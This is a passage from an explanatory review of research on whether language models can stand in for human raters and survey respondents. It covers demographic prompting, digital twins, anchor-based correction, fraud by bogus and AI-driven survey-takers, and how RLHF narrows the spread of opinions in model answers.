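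Correction with random anchors brought most of the improvement. Targeting gave the over-50s about 26 anchors instead of 22 and reduced their error by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. It also tripled the error for the youngest group. Targeting helped more on email politeness, where it reduced the over-50s' error from 13.6 to 11.2 points with about 12 anchors instead of 9, but the average error across age groups was slightly higher. Mehrotra and colleagues present their method as a way to help the groups that models estimate worst, and don't claim it is better overall.

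This sampling method doesn't always give small groups more anchors. In the offensiveness task, Black raters supplied about 7 of the 200 ratings, compared with 9 under random sampling. The error predictor also can't distinguish a group that the model simulates inaccurately from one whose members disagree with each other, so it assigns extra anchors to both. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that the additional work often falls on groups that are already marginalised, and say that developers should tell raters this and pay them accordingly.

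### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

A developer who is training a model on individual preferences has to decide which of them to collect from people. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition for this. A small model first estimates the probability p that a given person would prefer one reply to another. Three reference models make the same prediction, and their average m serves as a rough guide to the truth. The expected squared error of the small model's estimate is then

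m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

This is 0.57 if p is 0.9 and m is 0.3, but only 0.09 if both are 0.9. The method therefore favours comparisons where the small model is confident and the reference models' predictions suggest it is wrong.

It then adjusts these scores with two weights, one favouring people the developer has designated as important for the application and the other favouring people whose preferences the current labels represent badly. In the main experiments, a person whose labels score 0.77 for accuracy gets about 1.8 times the weight of someone at 0.90. The method picks one comparison at a time and updates the second weight after each choice. The chosen comparisons get true labels, and the rest usually keep the small model's estimates.

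The two weights can conflict. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a random tenth of people and switched off the second weight, that tenth received over a third of the budget. Their labels became much more accurate, but accuracy fell on average and for the worst-represented people.

With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the new method closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average prediction quality between models trained entirely on AI labels and models trained entirely on true ones. An existing selection method closed 50% to 59%. But the new method's lead was only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, which implies that the whole gap was small, roughly one to three points.

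Ding and colleagues describe the method as buying human feedback, but the "true" labels in these training experiments came from a language model, which had labelled the preferences of synthetic personas in a dataset called Roleplay. They used OpinionQA, which draws on real opinion surveys, only to test the choice of questions. The 75% to 86% figure therefore measures how well the method recovers one model's labels with a fifth of the queries, and it can't reveal errors that the models share. Thirteen people ranked the trained models' answers, and on average they ranked the new method's answers about level with those of a model trained on all the true labels. But like the participants in the PERSONA check, they were judging for a written profile and not for themselves.

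### Whether the anchors are human

All these methods need real people's own judgments as anchors. Developers usually recruit these people online, where fraud is common. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review from a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports estimated fraud rates of 15% to 30% in market research.

Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) is about people who sign up for surveys and answer untruthfully to collect the rewards. Pew tested three ways to remove them, using answers from 11,114 American adults in November 2024, according to *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026). Trap questions, such as whether people used a nonexistent social media platform called Fizzypress, improved the data somewhat, as did a commercial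 screening service. Matching respondents to voter records slightly increased error, because it mostly removed genuine people, such as those who wouldn't give their name or address.

Pew also reports that common checks for speed and repeated answers miss most bogus respondents. The DICES team used such checks to remove careless raters.

The problem is worse for some of the groups that developers most need to hear from. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to the study, bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers seek such people. In a 2023 test, survey errors for these two groups were nearly twice as large as for the general population. NORC adds that survey companies often go outside their own panels to fill quotas for small groups, and may verify only panel members.

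AI makes this fraud easier to automate. Pew Research Center's coding scheme for written answers includes a "Probable AI" category for replies that seem to come from a chatbot. Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish* reports that an AI survey-taker built by the political scientist Sean Westwood passed 99.8% of common data-quality checks. Pew's *Q&A* (2026) illustrates the financial incentive with a hypothetical person who makes $30,000 a month from five AI accounts that each take 200 surveys a day, at a dollar per survey.

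These findings are about survey-takers, and fraud may be more or less common among paid raters. But some rating projects recruit in similar places. Mehrotra and colleagues, for example, used ratings from Prolific, where people also sign themselves up.

False anchors can cancel a correction without the developer noticing. Pew notes that bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the subject. Suppose that a fifth of the 200 anchors in the earlier example come from people or bots that always answer "yes" when asked whether a reply is unsafe. The average anchor label rises from 0.53 to about 0.62, the same as the simulated average. The developer finds no gap and concludes that the simulated labels need no correction. If the bogus raters instead copied their answers from the simulated rater's own model, the gap would shrink by a fifth, to about −0.07.

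Targeted sampling could make this worse. An error predictor trained on a group's bogus ratings would predict a large gap between the model and the group, so the sampling would draw more ratings from the same source.

Pew avoids most of this fraud in its own polls by choosing home addresses at random and inviting people by post. Members of its panel could still use a chatbot, but nobody can open several accounts, and each member takes fewer than two surveys a month on average. Anchors recruited this way would probably cost much more than those from an online platform, but a developer could use fewer. In the example, 50 genuine anchors give a standard error of 0.06, but if a fifth of the anchors are always "yes", an error of about 0.09 remains however many the developer buys.

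## Does naming a group in the prompt bring the model closer to it?

Demographic prompting, or telling a model which group to judge as, is worth doing only if it brings the model's answers closer to the group's. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models. Naming a group brought most of the base models slightly closer to it. It had no effect on average for the instruction-tuned models that developers normally use, and on offensive language it moved their answers further from those of Black raters.

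The 7,210 English texts in the test were Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, work emails rated for politeness, and tweets rated for intimacy. The 971 people who rated them had given 43,402 judgments on five-point scales and reported their gender, age, race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues left out non-binary and Hispanic raters, among others, because there were too few to compare.

The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven came in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and a twelfth came only in an instruction-tuned version. The researchers prompted each model for a rating from A to E, sometimes with a line such as "You are 35 to 39 years old" before the request, and recorded the probability the model gave each letter.

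### Comparing whole distributions

One of the Reddit comments mocks old, religious politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from A (not at all) to E (very). The table shows their answers and those of the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. In the mean, A counts as 0 and E as 1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
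| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0.375 |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Llama, man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Llama, woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.05 |

The men and women have the same mean, although the men all chose the middle of the scale and the women split between its ends. To capture such differences, Occhipinti and colleagues score the similarity of two distributions as

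similarity = 1 − D/4

Here D is the Wasserstein distance, which Arif Khan and colleagues also used. To calculate it, multiply each share of probability that must move by the number of steps it moves, then add the results. The largest possible D on a five-point scale is 4, when everyone in one group chooses A and everyone in the other chooses E. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, 50% of the probability must move one step, from B to A, and 25% must move two steps, from C to E. So D is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the similarity is 0.75.

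Without a profile, Llama's ratings have a similarity score of about 0.76 with the men's and 0.64 with the women's. Telling the model that it is a man raises the first score to 0.91, but telling it that it is a woman raises the second only to 0.67. With the female profile, it goes from rating the comment too harshly to rating it almost harmless, so its mean ends up further from the women's even though the similarity score rises slightly. Four raters can't show what women in general think of the comment, but the example shows why a mean or similarity score alone can hide a profile's effect on the ratings.

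### Whose ratings a model matches without a profile

Even with no profile in the prompt, models match some groups of raters better than others. Averaged over the three tasks, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters best. Similarity to White raters exceeded similarity to Black raters by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the rating scale. The models also matched college-educated raters better than those with less education, and matched men and women about equally well. Occhipinti and colleagues cite an earlier study of two proprietary models that likewise found them furthest from Black raters, with little difference by gender.

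Part of the racial gap comes from the data. Each text had about six ratings, and often only one from a Black or Asian rater. Suppose White and Black people both split evenly between A and B on a text, and a model predicts exactly that. If there are two White raters and they choose one letter each, the model scores 1. A lone Black rater can choose only one of the two, so the model scores 0.875, even though its prediction was correct for both groups.

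Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The gaps shrank a lot for base models, and a few reversed. They also shrank for instruction-tuned models, but every one of those models still matched White raters better than Black raters. The direction of the racial gap is therefore more trustworthy than its size, at least for instruction-tuned models.

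The pattern also varies by task. On offensiveness, the average racial gap for instruction-tuned models was only 0.023, and nine of the twelve models matched raters with a high-school education or less better than they matched graduates. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that leans toward college-educated people on average also does so when flagging offensive replies.

### What a profile changes

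Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. It helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, left two unchanged and hurt five. The instruction-tuned models started 0.077 ahead, so the improvement doesn't make base models the better choice. Larger instruction-tuned models matched people better overall, but size had almost no relation to how much a profile helped.

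The average effect for instruction-tuned models is near zero because opposite effects on different groups offset each other. Profiles improved the match with White raters and men, and worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority ones. The results for education don't fit that description well, since profiles improved the match with raters who had no college education and worsened it with those who had graduate degrees.

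Most of the harm was in the offensiveness ratings, where a Black profile lowered the match with Black raters by 0.074 and a profile of a Black woman lowered the match with Black women by 0.087. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than raters in general, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080, exaggerating the real difference by about half.

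This exaggeration alone can't explain the worse match. A model that started at the average of all raters, 0.052 below Black raters, and moved up by 0.080 would end only 0.028 above them. The models probably already rated the comments at least as harshly as Black raters did. If Black raters averaged 0.35 and a model 0.36, adding 0.080 would increase the error from 0.01 to 0.09.

The results fit the explanation that a profile often changes how harsh or generous a model is in general, and that whether this improves the match with the group depends on where the model started. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the worse the match became, with a correlation of −0.93. On politeness, the models started too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so profiles that raised their ratings improved the match. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the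 direction that the group differed from everyone else.

Subtracting one group's figures from another's removes any shift that all profiles share. The table shows these differences for the average ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues report.

| Difference in mean rating | Human raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
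| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |

Instruction-tuned models come close to the real racial difference in ratings of intimacy, but exaggerate it for offensiveness and reverse it for politeness. They also predict that women will find comments more offensive than men do, although the men's and women's actual ratings barely differed. Only one of these four predictions is roughly right, and a developer using the models to find out which groups disagree would need human ratings to identify it.

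Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. Occhipinti and colleagues also tried a short interview in which the model states its own identity, a format that had reduced stereotyped language in tests by Lutz and colleagues. In this format, adding profiles made the instruction-tuned models match all sixteen groups less closely.

### Instruction tuning or earlier training

Profiles helped base models match every group but helped instruction-tuned models match only some. Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes this difference, because the two versions of each model share the same earlier training. Instruction tuning also seems to change whose views a model reflects by default. Base models usually matched the oldest raters best, while most instruction-tuned models best matched the youngest.

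Base models spread their probability across the scale, so any prediction they make overlaps with what some people chose, but this alone doesn't explain their average gain. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only each model's most likely rating, the gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032.

The comparison still doesn't show that tuning removes knowledge of groups. Without a profile, base models rated the comments as more offensive than people did. Most profiles lowered the models' ratings, which brought them closer to nearly everyone's. This coincidence may explain part of the base models' advantage. "Instruction tuning" also covers several kinds of training, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

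Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, blame the earlier training instead. They asked four small Llama and Qwen models to moderate posts, without giving them any profiles, and looked at "ghost predictions", labels that no human rater had chosen for that post. They built a numerical profile of each model from its uncertainty on these posts and compared it with similar profiles of human raters from different parts of the world. The larger models were more confident in their ghost predictions than the smaller ones.

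When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles on three of their four datasets, all four models were least like men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, even though this was the largest group of raters. Since the models came from two companies and differed in size, the researchers suspect a bias in the text that both companies used for training. But all four models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of later training.

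The pattern is also weak. If a group were typical, 25% of its members would be among the quarter of raters most like the model. For the young African men, the figure was 21% to 22%. With 169 men, that shortfall is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Agreement between the models adds little evidence, because Lai and colleagues compared every model with the same people. On the fourth dataset, the one these raters had labelled, the least similar group differed between models.

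### Training a model on real ratings

Prompting might fail because the models never learned how groups rate texts. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model this. They combined five existing sets of ratings, including the DICES safety ratings and the three sets that Occhipinti and colleagues later used, and trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict how a particular person would rate a text. One version was given only the text. Another was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third was given the text and an arbitrary number that identified the rater.

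When the model predicted how raters it had already seen would rate new texts, demographics helped somewhat and the rater's identifying number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number gave no further improvement. For raters the model had never seen, demographics were almost useless.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the gain from demographics came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data. Only one rater in the offensiveness set was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his description identified him, and the model could learn how he rated. Seventeen raters were White women in their fifties with college degrees, and for common profiles like theirs the model improved little or not at all.

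People with rare profiles may also have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly. The data can't rule this out, because when only one person has a profile, there is no second person to test the model on. But a developer who trains and tests a model on the same small panel could easily conclude that it has learned about groups when it has memorized individuals.

### Adding more attributes

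A natural response is to describe the rater more fully. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with every combination of the attributes available in five datasets, from one attribute to as many as nine. It measured agreement with human labels using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

Prompts with one to three attributes usually gave the best results, and prompts with the full set never did. On toxicity, a Mistral model improved from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave a rater's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. On politeness, adding race lowered a Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

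Eight attributes can be combined in 255 ways, and only one includes all eight, so the best partial description would probably beat the full one even if the attributes had no effect. The stronger evidence is that, on toxicity, the full description did significantly worse than the best one for most models. The researchers also found that the attributes that most influenced people's ratings did not reliably improve a model's ratings, so a developer would need human ratings to choose which attributes to include.

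On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that sometimes helped. It raised a Qwen model's agreement from 0.205 to 0.256. Occhipinti and colleagues found harm on the same kind of comments, but both results can be true. Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured agreement across all raters, most of whom were White in this dataset, so the overall figure could rise while the match with Black raters fell. They also asked the model how a person with certain traits would rate a comment, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues told the model it was that person.

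### Why a group predicts its members poorly

Two groups can differ in a way that matters to a developer while group membership says almost nothing about any one person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, describe a person's judgment as the sum of three parts:

judgment = baseline for the text + shift for the group + individual remainder

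Suppose that 40% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size would call a comment offensive. The baseline is 45%, and the shifts are −5 and +5 points. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of a total variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, or about 1%. Two people from the same group would agree about 51% of the time on average, compared with 50% for two people from different groups. A developer who asked several hundred people from each group would still probably find the ten-point difference.

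In the three datasets of human ratings that Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied, no single rater attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people rating the same text. In DICES, the most any attribute explained was 1.7%. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

Averaging ratings over many people in a group reduces the effect of individual differences but keeps the group's average difference from others, so a test on individuals can miss knowledge that would show up in a test on groups. This is a fair criticism of Orlikowski and colleagues, who tested predictions of individual ratings and note that results for groups might differ. It applies less to Occhipinti and colleagues, who compared models with groups, though these often had only one or two people per text.

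Wang, Zhang and colleagues prompted nine models with and without the rater's profile. For individuals, the profile raised accuracy only from 0.587 to 0.589, where 0.5 is chance. For groups, it cut the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.230, and for all raters together from 0.191 to 0.132.

Profiles helped most with predicting the average of all raters, which is odd because that doesn't require knowing how any group differs. The main reason may be that profiles made the models less likely to predict near-total agreement. Without a profile, the models estimated that fewer than 10% of people would object to 37% of the texts. With a profile, that share fell to 27%, closer to the true figure of 17%. Profiles can also lead a model to give different yes-or-no answers for different raters, so that its answers average out to something between 0 and 1. Both effects can occur even if the model is wrong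 about every group.

A direct test of such knowledge is whether a model can predict which way a group will differ from the baseline. Given only a profile, models nearly always predicted no difference. They did better when the prompt made them first reason about how the text might affect someone with those traits, recovering some of the groups' general tendencies, such as which groups object more often. But when a group reacted to a particular text in a way that its general tendency didn't predict, the models' accuracy in predicting the direction was less than four percentage points above chance.

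Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often made models' estimates worse, because the models reasoned about whether a comment met a definition of toxicity. In the format used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the model first estimates the public's reaction and then how the group's reaction differs, which may keep its reasoning on how people react.

### Better descriptions of a person

Supporters of simulation can accept most of this and reply that demographics are the wrong information to give a model, and there is good evidence for that. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a rater by how much each improved predictions of that rater's other judgments. Examples of the rater's past ratings worked best. Next came a "value profile", a short description of the rater's values that a language model writes after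 reading those ratings. The profile kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics added little, except on a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology predicted answers well.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters by value profile. On DICES, two clusters were enough to keep 60% of the useful information. One profile included "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other described sensitivity to potential harm. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. A developer who wants a simulated safety panel to disagree realistically might therefore do better to vary how easily its members take offence than to vary their race. Such a panel wouldn't show whether a system treats Black users worse, so the developer would still need to know the raters' demographics.

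Interviews provide even more information. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model than those in the rating experiments. The table shows how often the model predicted a person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

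| Prediction from | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model a person's demographics closed only about 5% of the gap between the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. Interviews and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of it. With only demographics, the model's answers matched the ones it gave with no information about the person more often (75%) than they matched the person's own answers (61%).

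Even with a much stronger model, demographic labels were not informative about individuals. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers rather than judgments of texts, so their study doesn't settle the question for simulated raters. Using interviews instead of demographics didn't clearly reduce racial differences in accuracy. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was a few points in both cases, and slightly larger with interviews.

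All these improvements depend on data from real people. A value profile of this kind needs a rater's past ratings. Each simulated respondent in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) uses about 175 answers from a real person. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues reported, $60 would buy about 46 human judgments. A shorter and cheaper interview might be enough, since a random fifth of the transcript still gave 67.1% accuracy.

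*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system trained on many people's answers. The system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics. But the questions came from survey families in its training data, so ratings of a new kind of chatbot behaviour would be a harder test.

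### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies tests whether a current frontier model, told only a rater's group, comes closer to that group's ratings of new texts. A good experiment would use unpublished texts, including chatbot replies, because the ratings in the existing datasets are public and models may have trained on them. It would also recruit enough people from the groups that Occhipinti and colleagues had to leave out.

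It would also need far more raters per text. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, fifty raters from each of two groups give a standard error of 0.06 for the difference on one text, which is larger than the 0.052 by which Black raters differed from everyone. Researchers would therefore have to average over several hundred texts, and use different raters for different texts so that a few unusual people don't affect every result.

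The most important comparison is between the right label and a wrong one. Researchers would ask each model to rate the same text with no profile, with the group's own label, with another group's label, and with an irrelevant detail such as a star sign. If a Black profile matches Black raters no better than a White or an Aries profile does, the label carries no useful information about the group. If it matches them better than those profiles but worse than no profile, the model has some information about the group but is too harsh overall, and a few human ratings could correct the harshness.

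The experiment should also ask each model for the percentage of the group that would object, since Amin and colleagues got good results that way and Occhipinti and colleagues didn't try it. If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, researchers could ask for percentages or repeat the question many times. To test the suspicion about instruction tuning, they would need a developer to provide versions of one model from before and after each stage of training.

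Finally, some prompts should include a few of a real person's past ratings, with and without the group label. If the label doesn't improve the model's predictions once it has those ratings, developers should spend their money on collecting ratings instead of refining demographic prompts. If the right label reliably gives more accurate predictions than the wrong one on new texts, supporters would have good grounds for using demographic prompts with groups they can't yet recruit.

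## Do simulated raters disagree as people do?

A developer can make a simulated panel look diverse by giving each member a different age, race, religion and voting record, and still get nearly the same answer from all of them. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September 2026, offers unusually detailed evidence of this because the researchers based their simulated people on real ones and asked both the same questions.

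### Digital twins of real respondents

Pew Research Center built digital twins of people who had answered surveys of its American Trends Panel, whose members it selects at random. It made twins of 6,700 respondents to the January 2026 survey, 3,398 to the March survey and 4,981 to the April survey. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated the twins' answers. Each prompt gave the person's demographics, religious attendance, voting history and ideology, along with 71 other items from a political survey they took in 2025. It also included a short "expert reflection", in which GPT-5.1, prompted to act as a social scientist, drew conclusions from the profile. The model answered one question at a time, with access to the twin's earlier answers.

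This test was easier than most real uses would be, since few developers know so much about their raters. But it was also harder in one way, because each twin answered individually, and Pew accepts that asking a model for a group's overall percentage is generally more accurate. Pew chose twins partly because two with similar profiles can disagree, as two real people might.

In Pew Research Center's comparison, simulated respondents disagreed much less than people do. Asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of the simulated respondents chose China, which was 56 points above the real share. Among real Americans, 24% thought both countries benefit equally, 19% weren't sure and 10% chose the United States. On 47% of the questions, the simulated respondents left at least one answer unchosen, which never happened in the human surveys. Where a question offered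 "not sure", people were about four times as likely as simulated respondents to choose it.

Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results were off by 12 percentage points on average, and the error was larger for some groups than for others.

| Group | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| All adults | 12.4 |
| White | 12.5 |
| Asian | 13.5 |
| Hispanic | 13.9 |
| Black | 15.1 |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 13.6 |
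| Republicans and Republican leaners | 16.1 |

The errors for both parties are larger than the error for all adults because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the groups are combined. The human figures for Black adults come from fewer people, so sampling noise may explain some of the higher error for that group. It can't explain the result for Republicans, who make up nearly half the public.

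*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of the same report, concludes that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. The twins also made common views nearly universal. For example, 97% of simulated Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, against 43% of real ones. The next table uses Pew Research Center figures to compare the distance between Democrats and Republicans on five questions.

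| Statement | Real gap (points) | Simulated gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conflict with Iran will make Iranians worse off | 39 | 81 |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 58 | 84 |
| Approve of President Trump (April) | 64 | 80 |
| People may film immigration officers | 28 | 27 |
| Immigration officers may cover their faces | 56 | 34 |

The simulated gap was too wide on three questions, about right on one and much too narrow on another, so a developer couldn't correct the results by shrinking every difference by the same proportion.

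The twins also missed a change in opinion. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, but simulated approval was 46% both times. Most of the error came from Republicans, whose twins stayed at 88% while real approval fell from 72% to 69%. A twin is unlikely to track such a shift because its political profile dates from 2025 and the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date. But the twins were generally no more accurate on questions that Pew had asked before, where the average error across more than 120 questions was also 12 points.

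### What carries over to rating tasks

The 12-point figure comes from opinion surveys, so it doesn't transfer to ratings. A rater reacts to a particular text, and the model has the same text in its prompt. The model doesn't need information about how well somebody sleeps or what was in the news last week. That might make ratings easier to simulate, but Mehrotra and colleagues found errors of 14 points or more when GPT-5.2 judged offensive comments for different age groups.

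The tendency to avoid certain answers is more likely to carry over to rating tasks, because they use similar scales. About 7% of the DICES safety ratings were neither "safe" nor "unsafe", and a simulated panel that never gave an unsure answer would lose them. Exaggerated group differences have already appeared in ratings. The instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested overstated the gap between Black and White raters' offensiveness ratings by about half.

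The lack of variety extends beyond political questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins with the people they simulate on 164 outcomes in 19 studies, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. According to the online research notes *synthetic respondents*, the twins' answers correlated with the people's at only 0.20 on average and varied significantly less on 94% of the outcomes.

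Raters sometimes disagree because they know different things. A rater who doesn't know that two medicines interact may approve a chatbot's advice to combine them. Models are poor at simulating this kind of ignorance. In the Pew surveys, 98% of twins but 52% of people could identify a right that the First Amendment guarantees. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* describes a study in which researchers told models to answer exam questions as weak, average or strong students would. The models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

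The choice of model also affects which opinions disappear. For *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), Pew Research Center also used GPT-5.1 to simulate the 6,700 people from the January survey.

| | Real adults | Opus 4.6 twins | GPT-5.1 twins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Think most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
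| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" or "not at all", while Opus tended to choose the middle. Their average errors were fairly close, at 13.3 and 11.4 points. If they treat safety scales the same way, a developer who simulated the same raters with each model could find many strong objections with GPT-5.1 and mostly mild ones with Opus.

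### Predicting how far raters will split

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on ratings in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They used models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and five datasets, which covered hate speech, emotions in online posts, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Each prompt included the original rating project's guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree.

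Ni and colleagues used two measures. The first is the correlation across items between the predicted and real spread of raters' answers. If a share p of raters say yes, the spread is p(1 − p), which is largest when they split evenly. A model scores well on this measure if it predicts which items are more contentious. The second measure is the average distance between the predicted share and the real one. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. If the real shares are 40% and 50%, a model that predicts 10% and 20% ranks the two items correctly but greatly understates the disagreement.

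For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the task closest to preference training, the best language model's correlation was only 0.23. Two small models that the researchers trained on human labels scored 0.02 or less. Much of this disagreement may therefore be impossible to predict from the text. Disagreement about hate speech was more predictable. The best language model reached 0.46, and the better of the two small models reached 0.55.

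The researchers also picked out 200 items per dataset on which at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority. Answering "50%" to every one of these items would be off by at most 17 points. The language models, averaged across model sizes, were off by 19 to 29 points on every dataset and with every style of prompt. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told that these items were contested. Still, they often favored one side where people were almost evenly divided.

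Models trained to reason at length did worse on these contested items than ordinary instruction-tuned models, winning only 18% of the comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed, and in 85% of them the reasoning model treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way. The models that Amin and colleagues studied did something similar when they checked comments against a definition of toxicity. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, since ordinary models usually improved when prompted to think step by step.

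Models show a similar weakness when labelling emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares the full distributions of human and model judgments and proposes ways to narrow the gap. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) summarises the finding that models reliably identify the most common label but don't reproduce the shape of human uncertainty.

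Models need to be compared with people, not only with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' agreement with people on how well a reply had done its task was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other. On two more subjective standards, it was 58% and 66% as high.

### Reward models on contested replies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined the models that steer training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of replies. They compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models prompted as judges. The scores followed the human averages less closely where raters disagreed and where people thought the replies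 were about equally good.

The second result matters because training will favour the reply that a reward model scores higher, even when people like both replies equally.

The result on disagreement is harder to interpret. When 25 raters spread themselves across a five-point scale, their average lands near the middle, so the most contested replies all have similar averages. This narrow range lowers the correlation between a model's scores and the average ratings, even if the model is no less accurate. For example, if a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.86 when the replies' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.55 when they have a standard deviation of 0.2. The most contested 2% also included only 15 replies. Jiang and colleagues compared scores with average ratings, so they didn't test whether a model can predict the disagreement itself.

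### How training narrows the answers

RLHF can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Developers usually reward a model for high-scoring replies and penalise it for drifting away from its starting point, with the strength of the penalty set by a number β. The behaviour that maximises reward minus penalty is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If seven of ten raters prefer reply A, the reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Suppose the model at first writes A and B equally often. If β is 1, the trained model writes A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.2, it writes A 98.6% of the time, and if β is 0.1, 99.98%. Developers usually set β well below 1 because they want good replies and have no reason to reproduce the raters' split.

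Training for reasoning further narrows the range of answers a model gives. In mathematics and coding, this training rewards only correct answers, so any probability the model assigns to other answers lowers its expected reward. That makes sense for arithmetic, but it does not train the model to represent a divided public.

This account concerns the replies that training rewards directly, and a model could in principle write uniform replies while keeping its knowledge of disagreement. But the evidence suggests that some of the narrowing spreads to simulated opinions, as it did in the Gemma model that Amin and colleagues tested. The research notes *AI-generated survey data* list an earlier example from 2023, in which Santurkar and colleagues compared OpenAI models with Pew's survey respondents and found that RLHF made the match worse.

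### Why randomness is not a second opinion

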